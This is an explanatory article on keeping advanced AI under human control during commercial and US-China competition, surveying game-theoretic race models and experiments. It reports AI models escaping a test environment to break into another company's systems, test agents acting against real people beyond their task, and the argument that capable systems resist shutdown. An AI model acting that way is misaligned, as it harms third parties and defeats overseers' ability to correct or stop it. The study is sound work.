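# Keeping advanced AI under human control amid commercial rivalry and national-security competition

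## What human control of AI means, and what it competes with

Human control of an artificial intelligence (AI) system means that people can direct it, correct it, restrict what it does and shut it down. Controllability is the degree to which they can do so, including when the system is very capable. Control is a concern with frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, because nobody writes out their behaviour in advance. Developers train a model on huge quantities of data, adjust it until its outputs score well, and then test it. They cannot fully predict how it will behave in situations that the training did not cover. Companies also increasingly run these models as agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision and can use tools such as a web browser, a programming environment or a payment account.

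The worry about losing control of AI is about as old as computing; Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener all raised it. The closest thing to a common reference today is the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which drew on more than 100 experts, including nominees of over 30 countries and international organisations. It defines control as the ability to influence a system's behaviour in a desired way, including the ability to adjust or halt a system that acts in unwanted ways.

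Control measures are the rules, tests, delays, usage limits and technical safeguards that people use to keep AI under human direction. Many are used for oversight. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests frontier models before release. Its *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* divides oversight into auditing a model for worrying tendencies before deployment, monitoring it in use, and investigating incidents afterwards.

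### Losing control

Loss of control occurs when an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot stop or correct it. Bengio and colleagues define it more narrowly, requiring that the system be outside anyone's control and that regaining control be extremely costly or impossible. A coding agent that deletes the wrong folder does not qualify, since its operator can switch it off and restore the backup.

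People can also lose control of an AI system that does not resist them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) counts passively ceding control as loss of control, alongside cases in which AI systems actively undermine control measures. For example, a tax authority that has dismissed everyone who knew how to assess a return by hand could still switch off its AI system, but it would then have no one to assess returns.

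Bengio and colleagues name three conditions for active loss of control. The system must be capable of undermining control, it must tend to do so, and people must deploy it where it has the opportunity. The tendency is the least intuitive condition because it requires no malice. Researchers once trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same spot of a game level. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. It had learned a goal that matched the intended one only in training. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) explains why a mistaken goal of that sort becomes dangerous in a very capable system. Almost any goal is harder to reach once a system is switched off, so a system that pursues its goal well has a reason to prevent that, whether or not it is conscious.

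An AI system's opportunity to do damage depends on human decisions about its access and permissions. A customer-service chatbot has few openings, while an agent with access to cloud computing and permission to open accounts has many more. Limiting access and permissions takes time and money, and Bengio and colleagues expect competitive pressure to tempt deployers to skimp on those limits.

There may be no single moment when everyone agrees that control has been lost. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* uses a graded scale, with the highest level reached when corrective measures no longer work and large-scale harm occurs. It describes a gradual loss of control as more likely than a sudden one, which would make early signs valuable but also easy to dispute.

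Experts disagree about how likely the severe cases are. Some think human extinction is plausible. Others hold that AI systems will never have the necessary capabilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues judged that existing systems posed no immediate risk of this kind, partly because agents still failed at long tasks, although the length of the tasks they could complete had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

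That summer, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had left an isolated test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. According to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026), Hugging Face contained the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own testing. OpenAI then deactivated the research model involved. It had not permanently lost control, as the strict definition requires, but for some days it did not know what its own models had done. Even after this, an October review, *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), found loss-of-control scenarios only weakly plausible. It still supported continued monitoring, on the ground that better measurement guards against both overreaction and inaction.

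*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, December 2026) reports from AISI's testing of frontier models that many of the properties that make it possible to catch a misbehaving system are weakening, some faster than AISI had anticipated. Although this does not settle how likely a catastrophe is, a record with no detected misbehavior will be less reassuring than it used to be. Control measures that work on present models may also need replacing for the next ones, under whatever competitive pressure exists then.

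### Whether anyone is in control, and who

Public debate about control conflates two questions, whether any human can direct the system at all and which humans direct it. Those humans could be the company that built it, an army that bought it, a government with legal power over both, or a rival state that has stolen a copy. A stolen model that follows the thief's instructions is still under human control, even though its original owner has no say in how that copy is used.

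The technical term "aligned" has the same ambiguity. Researchers call a system aligned when it tends to use its capabilities in line with human intentions or values, and Bengio and colleagues note that those humans may be developers, users, a community or society, depending on the context. For example, a model that faithfully carries out a general's intentions may seriously conflict with those of the parliament that funds it.

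A control measure can make an AI model easier to stop but also easier for one person to abuse. Suppose a government runs its police, tax and benefits offices on one AI model. Each office gives the model its own instructions, and staff sometimes find that they cannot halt it in the middle of a task. Engineers therefore install an override that lets only the minister stop or redirect the model everywhere within seconds. This reduces the danger that nobody can stop the model. But the minister can now cut off the benefits of everyone who signed a petition, which would once have required the cooperation of dozens of officials. Splitting the override key among five people would guard against a bad minister but make a shutdown slower.

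Rendall and colleagues expect states and their leaders to demand AI that serves their own interests, which may differ from humanity's. They also argue against the idea that an American monopoly on the most advanced AI would safeguard against dictatorship, since it could empower dictators inside the United States. An argument for human control is therefore not yet an argument for control by any particular party. A government that asks its rival to help keep AI under human control should expect the rival to ask which humans would have that control.

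### A common danger, ranked differently

Even rivals that are otherwise hostile share a selfish interest in keeping each other's AI systems controllable. A missile threatens its target, but an AI system that nobody controls endangers its owner as well as the owner's rivals, because no one can aim it at only one side.

Rendall and colleagues make this argument about superintelligence, AI that far exceeds people in nearly all intellectual work. They argue that at most one country could win a race between the United States and China to build it, while both could lose to the system itself. They conclude that the two governments have a vital interest in averting the race. Doubts about whether superintelligence is near, or possible, mainly make the argument less urgent, because its logic requires only a system that is powerful enough to harm its owner and that the owner cannot stop.

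People inside rival companies have acted on a similar thought. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for pacing, which means deliberately slowing gains in capability so that safety work can keep up. Nolan reported that they did not ask any company to slow down at that point. One of their main concerns was recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, over and over, faster than people can follow.

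The common interest is clearest in avoiding the worst outcomes and weaker for lesser harms. In the Hugging Face affair, the intrusion hit a company other than the one running the models. Bengio and colleagues treat this pattern as a market failure, because a company has less reason to pay to prevent harm that falls on third parties or is hard to trace. An owner who fears a catastrophe can still be careless about smaller accidents that happen to other people.

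Even if all parties accept that an uncontrolled AI system would be a disaster for everyone, they can disagree about whether it would be worse than losing to a rival. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning about this from the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the AI executive Alexandr Wang. During the Cold War, the slogan "Better dead than Red" implied that defeat by the adversary was worse than the risk of nuclear war. The three fear that officials in an AI race could reason the same way and tolerate a double-digit percentage risk of losing control.

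How a government ranks loss of control against defeat by a rival affects how much risk it will accept. A government that considers the two equally bad will accept ten extra percentage points of risk of losing control if doing so cuts its risk of defeat by more than ten points. A government that considers loss of control ten times as bad as defeat would need to cut its risk of defeat by more than a hundred points, which is impossible. Both can truthfully say they dread an uncontrolled AI, but only the first would ever make the trade. Formal models of racing start from rankings like these, and pollsters learn little about them from a question about control unless it names something the respondent would have to give up.

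Governments with identical rankings may also disagree about the odds. Rendall and colleagues point out that even developers who try to act responsibly will differ over what is safe, and that if many of them can go ahead independently, the least cautious may determine the outcome for everyone.

### What control costs

If control were free, the ranking would not matter much. But control measures can cost time, capability, freedom of use and secrecy.

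AISI has itself had to delay work for safety reasons. In one of its cyber tests, AI agents took sustained action against real people, well beyond their task. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute paused its highest-risk cyber tests, rebuilt parts of its security, and was able to resume most of its testing only around the start of October. A public institute can absorb such a pause, but a company that holds back a release for more testing risks losing market share to less cautious competitors, as Bengio and colleagues note.

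The same episode shows how control can limit capability. AISI had given its agents internet access because a real attacker would have it, and tightened that access afterwards. An agent with fewer tools is easier to contain but can do less, which here probably makes the test a little less like a real attack. A business that forbids its agents to make payments or change live software similarly gives up some capability to reduce the ways they can go wrong.

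Usage limits restrict what users can do with an AI system even when it works perfectly. If a supplier sells a model to an army on condition that a human officer approves every strike, the army gives up the option of striking without that approval, which its commanders may want in a fast-moving battle. It also lets a private company decide which options they have. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic was about a supplier's limits on military use, so it concerned both human control of AI and who holds that control.

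Outside oversight of AI reduces secrecy because outsiders can check only what they can see. A company that lets an independent evaluator examine an unreleased model also reveals how good the model is. Bengio and colleagues accept that developers have legitimate reasons to withhold information about training data, including intellectual property, competitive advantage and security, but add that withholding it can also conceal bad practice. The stakes are higher between states, because an inspector who confirms that a data centre is complying with an agreement may also learn how much computing power the other side has. Rendall and colleagues expect racing to promote secrecy, which would increase resistance to inspection just when inspection is most useful.

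How much a company loses by delaying depends on whether its rivals delay too. If one company waits three months for safety tests, it can lose its lead, the time by which it is ahead of its nearest rival. If all its rivals wait as well, it keeps that lead. The experts in Nolan's account explain the July statement by saying that no company can credibly slow down alone, so the companies want neutral rules that apply to all of them at once and a way to verify that a slowdown is happening. Such rules would make delay much less damaging to each company's position, but each would have to let someone inspect its work, and the loss of secrecy would offset part of the benefit.

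## When racing is rational although both sides fear losing control

Two governments can both fear losing control of advanced AI and still race each other to build it. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, offers an explanation. It treats each government as a player that chooses the option with the best expected payoff for itself, given what it expects its rival to do. A pair of choices is a Nash equilibrium if neither player could gain by changing its own choice alone. Real governments don't always choose this way, but a model shows which assumptions a race depends on. People who model the AI race reach opposite conclusions largely because they start from different assumptions.

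### The prisoner's dilemma and the trust game

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) describes two countries racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can replace human thinking in most economic and military tasks. Each country chooses a baseline pace or an accelerated one that puts less effort into reducing risk. The first to build AGI receives a payoff A, and the other receives a smaller payoff B. If both choose the same pace, each has a 50% chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the other's chance falls to x. If either accelerates, both suffer a harm c, which covers loss of control, misuse and conflict between great powers.

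Suppose that A is 10, B is 2, x is 25% and c is 1. The expected payoffs are then as follows, with the row country's first:

| | Rival is cautious | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| **Be cautious** | 6, 6 | 3, 7 |
| **Accelerate** | 7, 3 | 5, 5 |

Accelerating pays better whatever the rival does: 7 against 6 if the rival is cautious, 5 against 3 if it is not. Both countries therefore accelerate and get 5 each, although mutual caution would have given them 6. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Now raise the shared cost c to 3 and leave everything else alone:

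| | Rival is cautious | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| **Be cautious** | 6, 6 | 1, 5 |
| **Accelerate** | 5, 1 | 3, 3 |

A country facing a cautious rival now does better by staying cautious, since it gets 6 instead of 5, so mutual caution has become an equilibrium. Mutual acceleration is still one too, because a country that holds back alone gets 1 instead of 3. Game theorists call this a coordination game, and researchers who study AI races often call it a trust game or trust dilemma. Neither side wants to exploit the other, but each will accelerate if it expects the other to.

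The switch happens when c exceeds (0.5 − x)(A − B), the increase in a country's expected prize from being the only one to accelerate. That increase is 2 in the example. The two games require different diplomacy. In a prisoner's dilemma, a promise of restraint does not help unless something changes the payoffs, such as a penalty for breaking it. In a trust game, a country that convinces its rival that it is holding back gives the rival a reason to do the same.

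Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma. They reason that if superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, which is the motive for racing, then a race also risks war between great powers and loss of control, which states that care about survival should want to avoid. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, also rejects the prisoner's dilemma label. But the right label depends on the numbers and on whether both governments agree on them, as Abraham and colleagues assume they do. If one government believes that c is 1 and the other that it is 3, the first will accelerate regardless, and the second will accelerate too if it knows this, so a race can result even if only one government is complacent.

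Countries also revisit their decisions. In Abraham and colleagues' repeated version of the model, AGI arrives with some probability in each round, and both countries benefit from ordinary AI progress until it does. Each country threatens to accelerate permanently if the other ever accelerates. When AGI is unlikely to arrive in any one round, this threat can sustain caution even where a single round would be a prisoner's dilemma, provided that mutual caution benefits the countries more per round than mutual acceleration. The threat weakens as AGI gets closer because fewer rounds are likely to remain in which to carry it out. However, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) adds cumulative existential and systemic risks to a related model and finds that they could create conditions for cooperation.

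### The original race model

Much of this work goes back to *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in a journal in 2016). In its model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety level wins, and its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between teams.

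Each team trims its precautions until the extra chance of winning no longer makes up for the extra chance of a disaster. If no team knows its own or its rivals' capability, the probability of disaster with n teams is 1 − μ/(en), or zero where that formula would turn negative. With μ = 1, two fully hostile teams (e = 1) run a 50% risk of disaster, and five run an 80% risk. Halving the enmity between the two teams reduces their risk to zero.

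In a newer model, from *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), racing intensifies even more steeply as the number of labs grows. The share that racing labs devote to research is 11% with two labs, 50% with three, and 95%, the model's ceiling, with four or five. The model was fitted to the 50% figure, so the direction of the effect is more informative than the exact percentages.

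Armstrong and colleagues were also surprised to find that information makes the race more dangerous. In the two-team example, the risk rises from 50% to 67% once each team learns its own capability, because a team that knows it is weak cuts its precautions to compensate. The model assumes that each team decides once and cannot react to what a rival does. The enmity e also determines how bad a rival's success is for a team compared with a disaster. At e = 1 the two are equally bad, while at e = 0.1 a disaster is ten times as bad.

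### Putting a price on catastrophe

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, give catastrophe a variable of its own, separate from what a state loses by coming second. In their model, two states each choose to race towards superintelligence or to pause. Five quantities determine what happens:

- Δ, the capability gap, is how far the frontrunner is ahead of the laggard.
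- σ is technological uncertainty. The larger it is, the less a capability gap decides who wins.
- W is the winner's advantage. At W = 1 the loser of a safe race gets nothing, and at W = 0 it does as well as the winner.
- C is the cost of uncontrolled superintelligence, on a scale where a safe win is worth 1.
- s is the safety level, which is 1 for a state that pauses and 0.85 for one that races. A racing state that wins therefore causes a catastrophe 15% of the time.

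When both states make the same choice, the frontrunner wins with probability P = 1/(1+e^(−Δ/σ)), where e now stands for the mathematical constant (about 2.718) instead of enmity. A state that races while its rival pauses gets a boost of B = (1−s)/σ, which multiplies its odds of winning by e^B.

If two equally capable states (Δ = 0) compete under little uncertainty (σ = 0.1) for a prize that goes entirely to the winner (W = 1), each has a 0.50 chance of winning when both pause. If only one races, its boost of 0.15/0.1 = 1.5 raises its chance to about 0.82. Whether this gain is worth the danger depends on C.

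If the rival pauses, pausing too is worth 0.5. Racing wins 82% of the time, and each win is worth 0.85 − 0.15C on average, so racing is worth about 0.695 − 0.1226C. Pausing is therefore the better reply once C passes roughly 1.59. If the rival races, racing is worth 0.425 − 0.15C. Pausing is worth about 0.182 − 0.1226C, because the pausing state still wins safely 18% of the time but suffers the consequences if the rival wins and loses control. Pausing is then the better reply only when C passes about 8.86.

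These thresholds depend on how bad a government thinks catastrophe would be compared with defeat. If a safe win is the baseline, defeat is a loss of 1 and catastrophe is a loss of 1 + C. A government will therefore keep a mutual pause if it considers catastrophe more than about 2.6 times as bad as defeat. To pause while its rival races, it must consider catastrophe almost ten times as bad.

Roussel and colleagues divide the outcomes into four "worlds". When the states are evenly matched, the thresholds for C determine three of them. In Preemption, C is below 1.59 and both states race. In Trust, C is between 1.59 and 8.86, and both would keep a mutual pause, but each races if it expects the other to. In Safe Harmony, C is above 8.86 and both pause whatever they expect. The fourth world, Subversion, requires one state to be ahead. For example, with a gap of Δ = 0.2 and C = 2, the frontrunner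 prefers to pause even if the laggard races, but the laggard still races because doing so raises its own chance of winning from 12% to 38%.

The thresholds are sensitive to the other inputs. If the winner's advantage drops from 1 to 0.7, an evenly matched state will keep a mutual pause if C is at least 0.81. Doubling σ to 0.2 has a similar effect, with a threshold of 0.76, because cutting corners then gives less of an edge. Whether winning brings a decisive advantage is a separate dispute, which is part of the national-security case for speed.

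The 15% risk is the weakest of the inputs. Roussel and colleagues base it on surveys of AI researchers, including one in which between 38% and 51% of respondents saw at least a 10% chance of extremely bad outcomes. But the model needs something else, namely how much more dangerous a racing state is than a pausing one, and surveys about the overall prospects of AI do not measure that. Nor is it obvious that pausing would bring the risk down to zero, as the model assumes. Putting other figures into the same formulas, for evenly matched states with σ = 0.1 and W = 1, gives these results:

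| Chance of catastrophe if a racing state wins | Lone racer's chance of winning | C needed to keep a mutual pause | C needed to pause alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 62% | 2.93 | 5.16 |
| 15% | 82% | 1.59 | 8.86 |
| 30% | 95% | 0.58 | 21.27 |

A more dangerous race makes a mutual pause easier to keep, as one would expect. It also makes pausing alone harder to justify, which looks odd. This happens because s sets both the risk and the boost in speed, so a state that accepts twice the risk also gets twice the boost. In reality, some shortcuts are dangerous without saving much time. If a 5% risk gave the same boost that a 15% risk gives in the original model, the C needed to keep a mutual pause would be 6.77 instead of 2.93.

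The word "pause" also fits this model poorly. When both states pause, one of them still wins and gets its superintelligence safely, which is why a mutual pause is worth 0.5 to each. That describes slow and careful development better than a moratorium, an agreed halt until certain conditions are met. If nobody built superintelligence, both states would get whatever they think the status quo is worth, and the model has no term for that. A real moratorium might be more attractive than the model implies to a government that is content with its present position, and much less attractive to one in relative decline.

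### Pacing when safety research advances too

Developers can also pace themselves, a middle course between racing and pausing. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, model pacing with two profit-maximising firms, though they think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China. Each firm can set its development speed anywhere from 0 to 1, which is full speed, and change it at any moment. A safety threshold, representing the state of alignment research or of institutions, rises at a constant speed g between 0 and 1. There is no danger as long as the more capable firm stays at or below the threshold. Once that firm goes above it, a disaster can happen at any time and permanently end both firms' profits.

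A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's, so if both advance at full speed, profits grow at α − β. If both slow to a fraction g of full speed, profits grow at g(α−β). The firms discount future profits at a rate r, and in the simplest case the disaster rate above the threshold is a constant, λ. If both firms start at the threshold, pacing together is worth 1/(r − g(α−β)) times its starting yearly profit to each firm, and racing together is worth 1/(r + λ − (α−β)) times that profit. Pacing is worth at least as much as racing when λ ≥ (1−g)(α−β), meaning the disaster rate is at least as high as the growth rate the firms give up by slowing down.

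If r = 0.25, α − β = 0.2 and g = 0.5, all as yearly rates, the cut-off for the disaster rate λ is 0.1 and pacing is worth 6.67. At a disaster rate of 0.05 a year, racing is worth 10 and both firms prefer it, even though disaster is then certain to come eventually. At 0.2, racing is worth only 4, less than pacing.

This compares two outcomes that the firms reach together. To find what one firm will do if it doubts the other, Fudenberg and Koh work out the equilibria. Pacing cannot last if the disaster rate, λ, is below the cut-off of (1−g)(α−β). A firm that breaks away from a tie faces the same disaster rate as if both had raced, and it earns at least as much, so breaking away is the better choice whatever the rival does. From that cut-off upwards, pacing is an equilibrium, but racing remains one too until λ exceeds a higher cut-off, (1−g)α. If α is 0.5 and β is 0.3, the higher cut-off is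 0.25. At a disaster rate of 0.2, two firms could therefore be stuck in a race worth 4 to each when pacing would be worth 6.67, and neither could escape by slowing down alone. This is the trust game in a setting where firms can change their minds at any time.

Above the higher cut-off, a race can no longer sustain itself. The danger depends on the more capable firm, so a leader that slows to the safety threshold makes everyone safe until its rival catches up. If the disaster rate is high enough, the leader values that period of safety more than the part of its lead that it gives up. A firm that is behind or level cannot make everyone safe this way, because slowing down does not limit its rival's capability.

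Faster safety research lowers both cut-offs because firms that pace give up less growth. With g at 0.8 in the earlier example, pacing is worth 11.1 and beats racing even at the disaster rate of 0.05, which had favoured racing. But if the firms start far above the threshold, the leader keeps racing even under the pacing strategy, because waiting for safety research to catch up would take too long and leave it exposed. An agreement to pace is therefore easier to reach before capability gets far ahead of safety research.

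The analysis so far assumes that each firm can see what the other has built. Fudenberg and Koh also consider what happens when firms can keep new models hidden for a fixed time before deploying them. A firm that secretly speeds up can then build a lasting lead before its rival notices. Between the two cut-offs, firms can sustain pacing only if the delay is short enough. In the running example with α at 0.5, the longest workable delay is almost six years at a disaster rate of 0.2, but only about 11 months at a rate of 0.12. Below the lower cut-off, firms can't sustain pacing however open they are, while above the higher one they can sustain it with any delay. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside a company could shorten the delay, though revealing that much without giving away secrets is a problem in itself.

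Visibility matters even more in *Racing to Ruin* (2026), an earlier paper by the same economists, Fudenberg and Koh. In this model, a firm that stops cannot start again. If firms learn of each other's decisions too slowly, one that stops cannot count on its rival to follow in time, and there are equilibria in which neither ever stops and disaster is certain. Perfect transparency eliminates those equilibria. Trust, meaning confidence that the rival is rational, also matters. When it is low enough, every equilibrium ends in disaster.

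This is compatible with the finding of Armstrong and colleagues that information is dangerous, because the two results concern different kinds of information. In their case, a weak team learns how capable everyone is before a single irrevocable choice, and so learns that it needs to gamble. A firm that can see what a rival does over time can instead reciprocate restraint and make cheating unprofitable. AI companies release new models every few months and watch each other closely, so the second case seems nearer to their situation, at least until one of them is about to build something decisive.

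### When a larger catastrophe deters nobody

So far, making the catastrophe worse has always made restraint easier. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, a paper first circulated in December 2025, reaches the opposite conclusion: the size of the catastrophe has no effect at all on the decision to race. Tan's players are two states that are both close to deploying AGI. The first to deploy is the leader. It pays a cost I and, with probability π, gets a safe AGI worth V, of which the follower receives a share S. Otherwise the AGI is misaligned and both states suffer damage D. Their expected payoffs are:

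- Leader: (1−S)πV − (1−π)D − I
- Follower: SπV − (1−π)D

The catastrophe term, (1−π)D, is in both lines, so it cancels out when a state compares leading with following. The state prefers to lead whenever V exceeds I/((1−2S)π).

Suppose that V is 30, I is 10, D is 100, π is 80% and S is zero. The leader can expect to lose 6 and the follower 20, so each state hurries to deploy even though it expects to end up worse off. Tan calls the range of V where this happens the "suicide region". Here it runs from 12.5, where leading starts to beat following, to 37.5, where the leader would break even. If D were ten times as large, the lower end would stay at 12.5 and the upper end would rise to 262.5.

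The algebra is right, but the conclusion assumes that when one state waits, its rival deploys an equally unsafe system anyway, so the follower still faces the full risk. The model has no outcome in which both wait. If it had one that left both states at zero, waiting would be better than an expected loss of 6 for any state that trusted its rival to wait too. Adding that outcome would turn the model into a trust game with the same numbers. Tan acknowledges that Abraham and colleagues model the choice before a race begins, whereas Tan takes the rival's acceleration as given. But their model contains the same cancellation. When the rival accelerates, c is subtracted from the country's payoff whatever it does, so raising c from 1 to 3 leaves the advantage of accelerating at 2.

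The disagreement is about how much one side's restraint can achieve. If restraint neither persuades the rival to wait nor otherwise makes the outcome safer, the size of the catastrophe is irrelevant to the decision to race. Roussel and colleagues give lone restraint some value, since a pausing state may still win and would then do no harm. In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing model, restraint has value when the leader slows down. Tan's assumption fits a last-minute scramble between two states that cannot see each other's work. It fits much less well when governments are setting policy years ahead, or when one side is clearly in front and could use some of its lead for safety. Tan's discussion of monitoring supports this reading. A state that can verify that its rival cannot deploy for a long time has no need to hurry, although it may rush once it learns that the rival is nearly ready.

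In a variant of the model, a state believes that its own AGI would be safer than its rival's. The harm from a catastrophe, D, then no longer cancels out, and a larger D speeds up the race. In the example, believing that the rival's system is five percentage points less likely to be safe lowers the value at which a state prefers to lead from 12.5 to 6.25, and doubling D lowers it to zero. The state that worries most about catastrophe then has the strongest reason to deploy first. Both rivals can hold this belief about each other, though at least one must be wrong.

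Tan proposes requiring the leader to post money that it would forfeit if it deployed without a safety certificate, and guaranteeing the runner-up a share of the prize. To correct the incentives fully, forfeits alone would have to total twice the cost of a global catastrophe. Nobody could post that much, so they would be only a partial deterrent. Sharing the prize reduces the motive to race more directly. A calculation in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* also suggests focusing on the prize. In that model, the probability of catastrophe is 12% if labs stop competing for position but still ignore the harm they would do to others, and 33% if they count that harm in full but still compete.

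### People and language models in a race game

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested online whether real people behave like the players in these models. Participants played in pairs, each as a company developing a technology. In every round, they chose at the same time between Safe development, which moved them forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and earned them more points in that round. The game lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, far more than a player could earn from the rounds alone in a typical game.

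The risk fell on the winner, who could suffer a setback and lose everything. The probability of a setback rose with the winner's share of Unsafe choices, up to a cap of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. The two researchers had predicted that people would play more safely under the 90% cap than under the 60% cap, and that cautious people would choose Unsafe less often, but the results supported neither prediction.

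The rival's behaviour did predict Unsafe choices. Among players who were level with their rival and had just played safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had chosen Unsafe in the previous round. Players who were behind also took more risks, but that result is less certain than the paper's title suggests, because it was barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. The researchers found both patterns by exploring the data after their original predictions had failed, so a new experiment would have to confirm them.

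Both researchers then joined a larger team that tested language models in the same game. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) compared 340 human players with seven models, using 60 sequences of play from each model. The humans chose Unsafe in 56% of the first five rounds. OpenAI's GPT-5-nano chose it in 17%, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 in 22% and Claude Opus 5 in 33%, and three of Google's Gemini models in between 73% and 83%. GPT-5.4-nano, at 54%, was closest to the human average.

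The averages don't show how much more varied the human play was. The team grouped similar sequences of play into 11 common patterns. Humans used all of them, while GPT-5-nano stayed within three 95% of the time and Claude Opus 5 used only two. An instruction describing the company's executive as highly risk-seeking instead of highly risk-averse also raised the models' Unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Among the humans, measured risk preference had almost no relation to how they played.

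Language models may not follow the game well. In a separate check, Pham and colleagues questioned a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, about the rules and the state of play. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but correctly worked out how a round would change the state only 22% of the time and the expected payoff 17% of the time. The team did not report this check for the seven models in the main comparison, some of which are probably much better at it. A government that used such models to simulate a rival could see the simulated rival act cautiously or recklessly depending on the model and the wording of the prompt.

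The human results only partly bear on the dispute between the models. In this game a setback hurts only the winner, so a player's one selfish reason to care how recklessly the rival behaves is the risk of losing the prize. The experiment therefore cannot show whether a larger shared catastrophe would restrain people. It does suggest that players respond more to their rival's last move than to the size of the danger, as people would in a trust game.

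## The national-security argument for speed, and its critics

The race models take several things as given: how far ahead the leader is, how much winning is worth and how much speed a precaution costs. People who argue for speed on national-security grounds make definite claims about all of these. Their argument has four premises:

1. A rival will build very powerful AI whatever the United States does.
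2. The first country to build it will gain a large or lasting advantage.
3. Control measures cost the United States its lead.
4. Falling behind would be at least as bad as the added risk of losing control of AI.

Most public advocates of the national-security argument for speed are American and have China in mind, though a Chinese official could make the same argument about the United States. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, calls the resulting policy the "Regulation Sacrifice", in which a country drops its safety rules to win the race and plans to deal with the problems afterwards.

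### Whether China would build it anyway

In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model comparable to OpenAI's o1. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, took this as proof that Trump had been right to rescind Joe Biden's executive order on AI. Sacks wrote that the order had hamstrung American companies "without asking whether China would do the same".

Abiri thinks it is wrong to describe AI in China as unregulated. China has required security assessments of generative AI services since 2023, and one of them held up Baidu's ERNIE Bot for about six months. Rendall and colleagues add that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence.

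Both points are weaker than they seem. China's rules mostly cover political content, and Beijing dropped a planned licensing requirement in 2023, apparently to help its developers. A Chinese company can also get close to the frontier without a national plan to build superintelligence. Interconnects' *Kimi K3* reported that Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model ranked third on a widely used index of model quality, although the Chinese company had far fewer resources than its American rivals.

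A better objection is that China's progress depends partly on America's. *Against Racing to AGI* (Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025), which Abiri quotes, points out that catching up to the frontier is easier than pushing it forward. A follower can study released models, read published methods and hire people who have done the work before. If American companies slowed down, Chinese ones would therefore probably slow down somewhat too, even without an agreement, though nobody knows by how much.

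In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for an AI slowdown. Trump called the push a conspiracy that benefits China, while Chinese state media called it an American containment strategy, according to *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China* (Hsiao, 2026). Each side suspected that restraint would favour the other, and in a trust game that belief keeps players accelerating. China's foreign ministry, however, was not rejecting a slowdown outright but responding to Amodei's call for the United States to curb China's AI capabilities as part of the same plan, according to *China bristles at Anthropic CEO's 'fearmongering' about its AI development* (Associated Press, 2026).

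### What being first is worth

The Wall Street Journal opinion article *Trump Can Keep America’s AI Advantage* (2025) predicted that AI would probably become "the most powerful and strategic technology in history". Some writers go further, arguing that the first country with superintelligence could dominate the world. Rendall and colleagues describe how such a country might use AI to neutralise a rival's nuclear deterrent, either by locating its submarines and mobile missile launchers or by designing a missile defence that nothing gets through.

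The political scientist James Fearon doubts that winning the AI race would let a country dominate the losers. Rendall and colleagues cite his argument that a threatened country could take countermeasures that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also question whether the winner would gain complete dominance. New weapons still have to go through procurement and production, which gives a rival time to respond.

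Many advocates of speed never explain what advantage it would bring. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* criticizes "unspecified advantages", and Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks what a country is supposed to lead in. The United States could have the best model for hard mathematics while China has more AI at work in its factories and vehicles. A lead matters militarily if it lets one side do something the other cannot counter, such as disable the other's weapons through a cyberattack. A model's leaderboard rank is poor evidence of such a capability.

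### How far ahead the United States is

Most published estimates of the US lead over China compare closed models, which users can reach only through the developer's service, with open-weight models. Anyone can download an open-weight model's weights, the numbers it has learned, and run it. The comparison is a rough guide to the gap between the countries because the best closed models are American and the best open-weight models are Chinese.

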